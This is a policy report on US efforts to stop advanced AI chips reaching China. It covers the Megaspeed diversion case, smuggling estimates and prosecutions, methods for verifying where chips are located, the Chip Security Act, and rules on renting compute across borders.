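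Reports of how much Megaspeed bought vary, partly because they measure different things. Liang cites Bloomberg's figure of at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware imported through affiliates up to November 2025. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) gives more than $4.8 billion of chip purchases over two years, while Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals. Even the lowest figure is about 140 times the company's total assets at the end of 2023. Financing from a large customer could explain the gap, since new cloud companies often borrow against signed contracts. But a seller that looked at the accounts, the new owner and the main customer together had good reason to ask who the real buyer was.

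#### The inspection and the investigations

According to a joint timeline that the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published in November 2026, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity through its monitoring. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents did an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

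The account in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, differs from the American one on several points. The US departments describe the check as part of an enforcement action "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials". The ministry calls it a voluntary post-shipment verification on 24 June 2025 and says it was the first sign Singapore had of American interest in the company. Singapore's police had been investigating Megaspeed since February over possible false declarations about server purchases. They interviewed Alice Huang on the day of the American check and impounded her passport. The two governments had been investigating the same company for months, apparently without sharing information.

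Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police needed an offence under Singaporean law, such as a false declaration. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police had to find out whether they had then gone somewhere else. They needed records from the American supplier, Supermicro, and from the countries where the servers might have ended up. The ministry complains that Supermicro gave limited cooperation. Singaporean officials asked the US government for help in July 2025 and several more times from September, but received little.

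In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. The police are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed after the blacklisting that the investigation would continue.

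Neither government's account of the inspection gives the number of chips the agents found or expected to find. Megaspeed's equipment had also gone to Malaysia, and an end-use check at a company's office cannot account for servers in another country. To trace the equipment, investigators would have to match serial numbers from the suppliers with machines in each data centre, then repeat the check to make sure nobody had moved the machines between visits.

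#### Chips from other sellers

McGuire reports that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, potentially including Aivres, after Nvidia refused to sell to it in June 2025. The New York Times had identified Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, as a main supplier to Megaspeed. Inspur is a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The reports do not establish how many chips arrived this way or whether any of the sales broke the law.

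The Aivres route depends on a gap in the export rules, which generally apply when goods leave the United States. Nvidia or a distributor can therefore sell chips to a Chinese-owned company inside the country without a licence. If that company builds the chips into servers and sells them to a buyer in Singapore, the second sale is an export, but until November 2026 it generally needed no licence if the buyer passed as Singaporean. The five-country licence now covers the second sale, but not sales within the United States. A Chinese-owned assembler can still buy chips there and look for customers in countries to which exports don't need a licence.

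Nvidia sells most of its chips through server makers and distributors, so a "no sell" entry on its own blacklist works only if those companies know about it and follow it. A government licence requirement binds everyone in the supply chain, which is a good reason not to let one company decide who can buy the chips.

#### The disputed handover

The most serious allegation about the US government concerns how the Megaspeed case moved from Commerce to Justice. The New York Times reported on 9 November 2026 that Commerce had halted its investigation after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in (recounted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that Nvidia's general counsel reportedly contacted the investigators and cited approval from senior Commerce officials. Commerce officials deny that those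 leaders told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case.

The joint statement presents the transfer as the normal next step after the June inspection. Both versions fit the known dates, because an agency can hand a case to prosecutors either because it is strong or to get rid of it because it is awkward. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee, which wants to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

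Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full count with serial numbers could clear the company or badly damage it, but few people will believe a count by a law firm paid by Megaspeed unless investigators can repeat it.

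#### The listing and the testimony

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. The six include its parent Swiftdata, its affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand, and a Singapore company owned by Alibaba that had a financial arrangement with one of the affiliates. Anyone who wants to send them an item covered by the EAR now needs a licence, and BIS will presume denial.

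The stated ground for the listings is narrower than much of the news coverage suggests. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule as citing a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, not a finding that diversion took place. BIS can act on risk because the Entity List is a preventive measure, with a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial. This makes the delay harder to explain. The evidence that led Nvidia to stop selling in June 2025 might well have supported a listing then, but BIS acted 17 months later, after the case had become a public scandal. BIS may have waited to protect the criminal investigation, but other sellers had no public warning in the meantime.

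Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He acknowledged for the first time that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that the company had complied with export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Senators also asked about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The relationship matters for enforcement because it may be a conflict of interest in a company that vets its own customers.

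Huang did not tell the senators how many chips went to Megaspeed, the number they most wanted, and McGuire describes his answers as evasive. Huang testified that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not answer for the companies his customers sold to. Under the "knowledge" standard, not knowing is a defence only if Nvidia did not deliberately avoid finding out. Huang is right that a manufacturer cannot see every resale, but that is also a reason not to rely on manufacturers to police resales. McGuire calls the affair a "massive compliance failure" at Nvidia, which seems fair even if investigators find that nobody there broke the law.

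### How many chips reach China illegally

Researchers estimate the number of smuggled chips from indirect evidence, such as trade records, reported deals and resellers' offers, because nobody counts them directly. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. A later estimate by Epoch AI has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

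Grunewald and Fist counted chips smuggled in a single year, while Epoch added up computing power over several years, so the second figure does not mean that smuggling rose almost fivefold in a year. The newer estimate's range is proportionally narrower, but its upper end is still more than five times its lower end. At the low end, smuggling is a useful supplement to China's own supply, but at the high end it provides a large part of the country's AI computing power, which would mean the licensing system has failed at its main task.

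Megaspeed's reported $4.6 billion of imports would buy about 130,000 chips, assuming $35,000 per chip including its share of the server. That is close to the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Megaspeed could account for a noticeable share of that total if most of the chips went to China, but it contributed little if most are still running in Malaysian data centres. Even then, its Chinese customers may have used the chips remotely. Counting the company's machines would therefore improve the estimate of total smuggling as well as the criminal case.

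### Prosecutions

The Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six investigations under the current Trump administration. The allegations cover billions of dollars' worth of chips in total, but most of the known cases are much smaller.

Besides the ALX Solutions case described earlier, prosecutors won guilty pleas in October 2025 from the Texas company Hao Global and its owner. The Justice Department said that they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers to hide the contents and destination. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending 400 older A100 chips to China through other countries, and said that agents had stopped two further shipments.

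One case accounts for most of the money in chip diversion prosecutions. Prosecutors in New York brought it in March 2026 against three people connected with Supermicro. They allege that a South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that conspirators sent a large part of them on to China. Supermicro was not a defendant, and the charges have not been proven in court.

The proven cases are tiny compared with the estimates. At the same assumed price of $35,000, the Hao Global chips number fewer than 5,000, under 1% of Epoch's median. Buyers in China and many of the middlemen are out of prosecutors' reach, and an indictment does not recover the chips. Prosecution probably does more to deter the American sellers and executives whose help a large scheme needs. They have much more to fear from a prison sentence than from a fine that an employer might treat as a cost of business.

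### The capacity of BIS

BIS has few people to license, inspect and investigate exports. It has had between 500 and 600 staff in recent years, and they handle every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Exporters filed nearly 38,000 licence applications in fiscal 2023. Congress raised the bureau's budget from about $191 million in fiscal 2025 to about $235 million in fiscal 2026, which is still around a twentieth of what Megaspeed reportedly spent on Nvidia hardware. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that a single export control officer covered South-East Asia and Australia.

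The five-country licence adds to the work in that region, because reviewers now have to examine local buyers in Malaysia and Singapore who needed no licence before, and each condition they attach has to be inspected later. If BIS does not add staff, it can approve applications after a shallow review, which defeats the purpose of the licence, or let them pile up, which hurts honest buyers and pushes them toward other suppliers. It could also concentrate on the largest orders, since a few hundred buyers probably account for most of the computing power, but smugglers could then split their purchases into smaller orders.

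Enforcement faces constraints besides money. The joint statement on Megaspeed highlights an eighteen-fold increase in export-control penalties over the Biden administration, but a few large settlements can produce such an increase without many more inspections. Confidence in the bureau's leadership also seems low. Its announcement of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is odd for an agency announcing its own rule.

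McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres in South-East Asia and elsewhere. For chips already delivered, they would have to trace several years of sales through server makers, distributors and shell companies in several countries, and some of the records may no longer exist.

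## Checking where chips are after they are sold

An export licence specifies where the chips should be, but BIS has few ways to check whether they are still there a year later. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares checks that officials could introduce within about a year. The table adds satellite positioning and the owner's own report of where the chips are, both of which come from other proposals.

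| Method | How closely it fixes the location | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | The exact machine | Needs staff and access; the owner can stage the room |
| Live video | The exact machine, if the picture is real | Staged or synthetic footage |
| Request to return a chip | Within a day or two's shipping | Tests only a sample |
| Owner's attestation | Whatever the owner writes | The owner may lie |
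| Satellite positioning | About 3 to 100 metres outdoors | Easy to fake, and the signal is weak indoors |
| Timed signals | About 10 to 1,000 km | Coarse, and depends on a secret key |

### Inspections and the owner's word

In an on-site audit, inspectors pick a sample of chips and compare the serial numbers with a list. This list is often inadequate, because BIS's licence and shipping records show how much a buyer has received over the years, which may differ from what should be in a particular building today. The ordinary record-keeping rules don't require buyers to keep an inventory. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could require one from other buyers, as it did from foreign data centres in its 2024 approval scheme.

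Owners can deceive even inspectors who have a good list. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators set up non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped to China, complete with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore have to switch machines on and, ideally, verify the chips' identity electronically.

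Live video is cheaper than a visit. An auditor can direct an employee with a camera around the building and ask to see a particular rack or a code held up to the lens, which makes it harder to fake the inspection with recorded or AI-generated footage. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses sealed cameras to monitor nuclear material. But an inspector who checks only the address on the licence may discover that chips are missing without finding out where they went. The agency's early inspections similarly concentrated on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s.

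Return requests need no visit at all. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A small sample can reveal a large diversion. If an owner has moved a tenth of its chips to China and BIS asks for 20, the chance that at least one of the 20 is missing is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The calculation assumes that the owner can't retrieve a chip in time or submit a convincing fake. The burden on honest owners would be small, since data centres replace broken chips anyway. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

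All these checks require staff, and BIS has too few. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would end the shortage and propose that BIS accredit private auditors. No such scheme exists yet.

An owner's attestation, a signed statement that the chips are where they should be, costs almost nothing but is the easiest check to falsify. It still has some legal value because a false statement to BIS is an offence under the EAR, and prosecutors may find it easier to prove that a statement was false than who moved the chips.

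Satellite positioning, such as GPS, is an alternative, but a regulator can't rely on it against a smuggler. AI chips sit inside buildings full of metal and radio interference, where the signals are weak. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted and can be faked. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, cites researchers who did this with about $200 of equipment. GPS could still help an honest company keep track of its stock.

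### Timing a chip's reply

The timed method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A manufacturer or regulator sets up trusted computers, known as landmark servers, at known locations. A check then has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a challenge, a fresh random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
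3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against its record for that chip. A valid signature shows that the reply came from something holding the right key, and the fresh number rules out a recording of an older reply.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The formula for the last step is:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 1 millisecond over fibre means the chip is within about 100 km of the sender. A radio or laser link could be faster, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers 300 km per millisecond, so the chip can't be more than 150 km away. The round trip includes any time the chip spends computing its reply, which means the chip is closer than these limits suggest.

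If a chip in a Malaysian data centre replies to a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds, it is at most 10 × 150 = 1,500 km away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, and the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip can't be in either place. The reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because much of Indonesia and parts of Thailand and Vietnam are also within 1,500 km of Singapore. But enforcing a ban on exports to China only requires showing that the chip isn't in China.

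IAPS works through a similar example with measured internet delays. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach one in Osaka. At fibre speed it can travel at most 933 km in that time, so a chip with that delay can't be in China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. This is far more than the real distance of less than 1,400 km because internet traffic seldom takes the direct route. From the second delay, the regulator can tell only that the chip might be in China, which is a reason to investigate.

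Under the stricter vacuum limit, the Tokyo chip could be anywhere within 1,400 km of Osaka. That area includes Shanghai, so an honest owner would fail the test. In IAPS's experiments with real delays, such false alarms seemed likely to be common, perhaps occurring in more than half of cases. A regulator can use the fibre limit and accept a small risk of being fooled, or use the vacuum limit and install servers much closer to the chips.

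### Sites near the border

The closer a server is to forbidden territory, the less delay a regulator can accept. For the server in Singapore, a round trip under about 13 milliseconds rules out Hainan, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to reply within about 0.9 milliseconds. For a server 30 km from the border, the limit would be 0.2 milliseconds.

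The Singapore server can't confirm the location of a chip in Hanoi, because even light needs more than 14 milliseconds for the round trip. The regulator therefore has to put a server near each site it wants to check. IAPS estimates that several servers would be enough for a region such as North America, Africa or Western Europe, while East Asia would need about one per major city or subregion.

Very short time limits are difficult to meet over an ordinary connection because a reply has to pass through the host computer's software, a network card and several routers, each of which adds a varying delay. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) explains that this variation matters as much as the average delay because the server has to set its limit above the slowest honest replies. Every extra millisecond of allowance lets a chip on a fast private line be about 100 km farther away without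 detection.

Long routes can also make the delay almost useless for estimating distance. The average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, according to IAPS, nearly the same as from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

### Why security depends on the key

An owner can always make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer than the speed of light allows. Delaying replies therefore doesn't help a smuggler much if the regulator treats every late reply as a failure to show that the chip is outside China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) adds that long delays produce a very large range of possible locations, which is itself suspicious.

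Ruling out a country is simpler and safer than estimating a chip's specific location. A system that estimates location by combining signal delays to several servers is easier to mislead. IAPS cites an experiment in which researchers shifted a computer's estimated position by up to 1,000 km by adding delays, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection.

The hard limit applies to whatever device signed the reply. If someone copies a chip's secret key into a device near the server, that device can answer in time while the real chip works in Shenzhen. According to AI Frontiers, James Petrie, a computing security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, says Nvidia's public documents show that the key is on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools. If each chip has its own key, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to do this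 10,000 times, unless a design flaw exposed many keys at once.

Existing chips may not protect their keys well enough against a government laboratory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes pairing AI chips with a device that has stronger physical protection for its identity key, and argues that this would make location checks much more trustworthy. The landmark servers also need protection because anyone who controls one can report false delays, which is a good reason to keep them out of the country the regulator is trying to rule out.

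### Trials and costs

Engineers have tested the timed method on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the test used ordinary servers rented from Google's cloud, which suggests that a regulator wouldn't have to build its own network. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. The test makes it hard to dispute that the method can work, but regulators also need to know how well it works across hundreds of thousands of chips and against owners who try to cheat.

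Research on locating other computers gives some idea of how accurately chips could be located. IAPS cites recent algorithms with a median error below 10 km where servers are plentiful and well placed. The error can reach about 1,000 km where servers are sparse. Much of this research also didn't involve an owner trying to deceive the system.

Rajaraman and colleagues designed a 5G radio into the same package as the chip to reduce the variation in delays, since replies would then bypass the owner's computer and software. A licensed carrier would run a private radio cell at each approved site. In their simulations, replies over ordinary 5G took between about 27 and 57 milliseconds. With a faster type of 5G service, the gap between the quickest honest reply and the acceptance limit fell to 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 km of fibre. The system then rejected every reply sent over a fibre line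 from 300 km away. With ordinary 5G, it did so only at 2,000 km.

The design also allows for compliant chips that occasionally respond late. Each time a chip passes a check, it receives a short lease, a signed permission to keep computing. If the lease runs out, the chip stops until it passes another check. The server flags any chip that fails nine or more of its last 1,000 checks. A compliant chip should fail that many in only about one in a million sets of 1,000 checks.

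The 5G design has only been simulated, with one device on an otherwise empty network, and it needs hardware that no chip now in use has. It may eventually suit sites where the ordinary internet is too variable, but a 260 km margin is too wide for checking chips in Hanoi.

For existing chips, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the timed method would cost less than $1 million for firmware (the chips' built-in software), plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each. An earlier IAPS estimate was lower, at under $1 million in total for several years, because it assumed a few dozen servers at most. The highest annual figure is about 5% of BIS's budget for fiscal 2026, so cost is a weak argument against the method.

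Estimates of how long it would take vary more. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but estimates two to four years. A firmware update could be quick, but if regulators decide they need better-protected keys, they will have to wait for new chips. Major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, according to Transformer.

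### Nvidia's software

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025. Operators install the tool to see where their chips are, monitor the machines' health and verify their integrity cryptographically. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as free and open source. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that it judges location from data reported by the servers and from communication delays.

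The tool was optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 chips, probably less than 1% of the world's AI compute.

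The requirement would be a real improvement because it would apply to a company like Megaspeed. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an operator who controls the software can switch it off or remove it. The requirement gives Nvidia grounds to stop supplying a customer whose chips it can no longer track, but Nvidia would make that decision itself, and it profits from the sales. The tool also can't track chips that smugglers divert before anyone installs them.

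Honest businesses seem willing to accept the tool if it gets them chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American supplier International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would use it if that helped customers get approved. He worried more that the licensing rules would end up "vilifying an entire region".

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would replace this voluntary arrangement with a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it on 9 May 2025, and two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a House version six days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

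The bill leaves the choice of method open. The March text covers mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical security, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists the main options as inspections, company attestations and timed signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the text as letting the Commerce Department choose any one of them. A cautious commerce secretary might therefore satisfy the law with a form that owners sign once a year. However, the mechanism must also allow, as far as practicable, "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted the chips.

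The original bill gave the government 180 days to introduce the requirement, and the March text gives it a year. At the current pace of sales, most of the AI compute in existence when the requirement begins will have been sold during that year. A firmware update could also cover older chips if their owners installed it, but the requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred abroad.

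Like the AI Overwatch Act, the bill is due to be included in the annual defence bill, according to Faisal. It was not yet law on 5 December 2026, and its final text may differ from the March version.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects to the word "periodic". She argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, like nuclear inspections, because a regular schedule gives owners time to move machines in or out before the inspectors arrive. The alleged replica servers in the Supermicro case support her point, since filling a room with convincing fakes takes preparation. The Commerce Department could require such inspections in its rules without a change to the bill. Getting a host government to admit American officials at a day's notice would be harder, which is a reason to use video checks and return requests that begin with a message to the owner.

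### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025 it had joined other trade groups in asking Congress for a full technical review before legislating. At that time, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still saying publicly that there was no evidence of diversion, according to Transformer. He has since acknowledged the smuggling, and Nvidia now presents location tracking as one way to address it.

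Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that company representatives working with him on the technical questions had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but his account is probably accurate because it fits the H100 demonstration and the tool Nvidia already sells to customers as a way to see where their chips are.

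The association is still right that nobody has tested the method widely against determined cheating. Part of the disagreement comes from using "feasible" for two standards. A system that catches careless smugglers and makes smuggling harder for the rest is feasible now. One that could withstand an intelligence service with physical possession of the chips may need new hardware. The bill calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, which suggests the lower standard. IAPS compares a system that meets this lower standard to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through.

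### Back doors

Chinese officials raised a different objection in 2025, when they questioned the security of Nvidia's chips as the American tracking bill was moving forward. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches" or back doors (hidden ways to disable a chip or read its data) and argued that both were bad ideas. When senators moved to add the three chip measures to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

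The basic timed method needs neither kind of back door. It reveals that a certain chip exists and is within a certain distance of the server, but nothing about the data or the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a version that reveals even less, in which the device measures its own distance from a server and proves only that it is inside an allowed area.

The Chinese concern is more reasonable if a failed check has automatic consequences. The leases in the 5G design are in effect a kill switch, because a chip that can't reach the server stops working. A hospital in Jakarta that depended on such chips would have to trust Washington never to withdraw permission in a trade dispute, and to protect the servers from anyone else who wanted to shut the chips off. Critics of location checks also cite the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American proposal for encryption hardware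 with built-in government access.

If foreign buyers distrust American chips, some will look to Huawei or other suppliers. AI Frontiers argues, however, that checks could help buyers in countries with a high risk of smuggling by making Washington more willing to allow sales to them. Both effects are plausible, but a check that only reports location seems likely to attract more buyers than it drives away, as long as Chinese chips remain scarce and weaker. Adding remote shutdown would give buyers a much stronger reason to leave, so a government that wants it should expect to lose sales and trust.

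### When a chip stops answering

A chip may stop replying for many innocent reasons, such as a fault, the owner taking it out of service, or a firewall blocking the server's messages. If one honest reply in 1,000 misses the limit, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about ten failures in every round of checks. The same site would also lose about 45 chips a year to faults, at the replacement rate in the American study. But if 500 chips from the same shipment stop replying within a week, ordinary breakdowns are very unlikely to be the cause.

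A chip that never responds is harder to notice. The timed method works only after someone installs and connects the chip, so it can't show where a crate went between the airport and the data centre. A central registry would let officials look for chips that shipped months ago but never checked in. They would learn of a diversion late, but still much sooner than investigators who start from old invoices.

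The regulator's next options depend on its links to the data centre. In case A, where an American company owns the centre, the government can order the company to account for the missing chips. The company has little reason to hide the loss of a few chips and would risk a lot by doing so.

In case B, where a local company owns the centre, BIS can ask for a video walk-through or the return of particular chips, and then ask the host government to agree to a visit. If the owner refuses, BIS can withhold licences for the owner's next deliveries. But location checks don't reveal who is using the chips, so an owner can pass every check while renting all the chips to a Chinese laboratory.

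In case C, the chips are in a state that won't cooperate. If a diverted chip once replied to a location check from Malaysia, investigators have a record of its serial number, its buyer and the date of its last reply. They can use this record against the seller and the middlemen outside the uncooperative state, but they can't recover the chip. BIS could make regular replies a condition of licensing chips for sale to China, but the Chinese government could order the chips' owners to block the signals. Investigators could then learn nothing about a particular chip from its failure to reply. A lease could stop such chips from working, but only if the manufacturer had built the mechanism in before the sale.

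In Case D, the regulator has nothing to check, because Huawei's chips at Horinger hold no key that an American server would recognise. Huawei also has no reason to add one.

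## Controlling computing power rented across borders

A Chinese laboratory can train a model on rented chips in Malaysia without taking possession of them. It sends code and data over the internet and receives the finished model as a file. Until November 2026, US export law mostly did not restrict this arrangement, even when selling the laboratory the same chips would have required a licence.

### Why renting was not an export

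The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control the movement of goods, software and technology. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that the EAR did not cover the sale of computing capacity over a network, because the provider sends the customer no machine, program or technical data. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly concluded that foreigners could use software on an American server from abroad as long as they could not download it or receive any of its code.

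That reading did little harm while most customers rented servers for websites and office software. But a laboratory training an AI model needs only the calculations and can download the result, so it loses little by renting.

IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that Chinese companies may be renting 670,000 H100-equivalents, which it says would raise China's access to advanced compute by about 60% in 2026. That percentage implies a starting stock of about 1.1 million, but Epoch AI's estimates imply nearly 2 million, which would make the increase about a third. The reported rental total is about as large as Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled to China through 2025, and much of the renting was legal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips, after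 the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the legal gap.

### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

Banks have to establish who their customers are and who ultimately owns them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in October 2023, proposes that companies selling AI computing power carry out similar know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The checks would apply only above a high compute threshold, so that most customers would not notice them.

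In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its owners, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was based on an order Donald Trump signed in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rented American servers, and on an October 2023 order in which Joe Biden added the part about AI training.

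The department had not finalised the rule when Biden left office in January 2025, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day. Even if the rule had taken effect, it would mainly have produced information, since customers would not have needed a licence to rent chips. It also would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own servers.

The US still requires customer checks through individual export licences. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the Trump administration has imposed many of the AI Diffusion Rule's know-your-customer requirements on particular countries and deals. Exporters selling H200 chips must also name any intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. But BIS can attach such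 conditions only where a sale needs a licence, and until November most sales to Malaysian data centres did not need one.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their shipment. The US House of Representatives passed its version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Act would not restrict any customer directly, because BIS would still have to write the rules.

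The House text and the Senate's version, S. 3519, differ over which cloud services BIS could regulate. The US standards agency, NIST, distinguishes three kinds:

- With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents machines and installs its own software.
- With platform as a service, the provider also runs the underlying software, and the customer uses its tools to build or train something.
- With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program, such as a chatbot.

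The Senate text covers only the rental of bare machines. A Chinese laboratory barred from renting those could train the same model on a managed platform, possibly on the same chips. IAPS recommends adding platforms, including any managed service for developing, training, fine-tuning or running a model. This seems clearly right, because a provider could otherwise escape the law by adding a layer of its own software to the machines it rents out.

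The House text appears to cover finished software too, which would give BIS clear authority over who may use American AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals. The department relied on controls meant for military and intelligence users, and its letter left unclear whether using a model over the internet counted as exporting it. Anthropic shut off access anyway. IAPS suggests that a carefully limited power over software services could be better than stretching older powers that do not fit. But Congress could decide whether foreigners may rent chips to build their own models without deciding whether they may use finished American ones.

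Both versions also need to make clear whether they cover subsidiaries. As IAPS summarises it, the Senate text covers governments, companies located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and persons under those countries' jurisdiction. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company does not obviously fit any of these categories, although the headquarters test in BIS's own rules would cover it.

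### The November 2026 rule

BIS restricted renting without waiting for the Act by regulating exports and transfers of the chips. Since 19 November 2026, section 744.24 of the EAR has required a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, for some data centres. The requirement applies if the party sending the chips knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that the headquarters test covers, such as Alibaba and its foreign subsidiaries. Significant means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across the chips. BIS decides on applications case by case.

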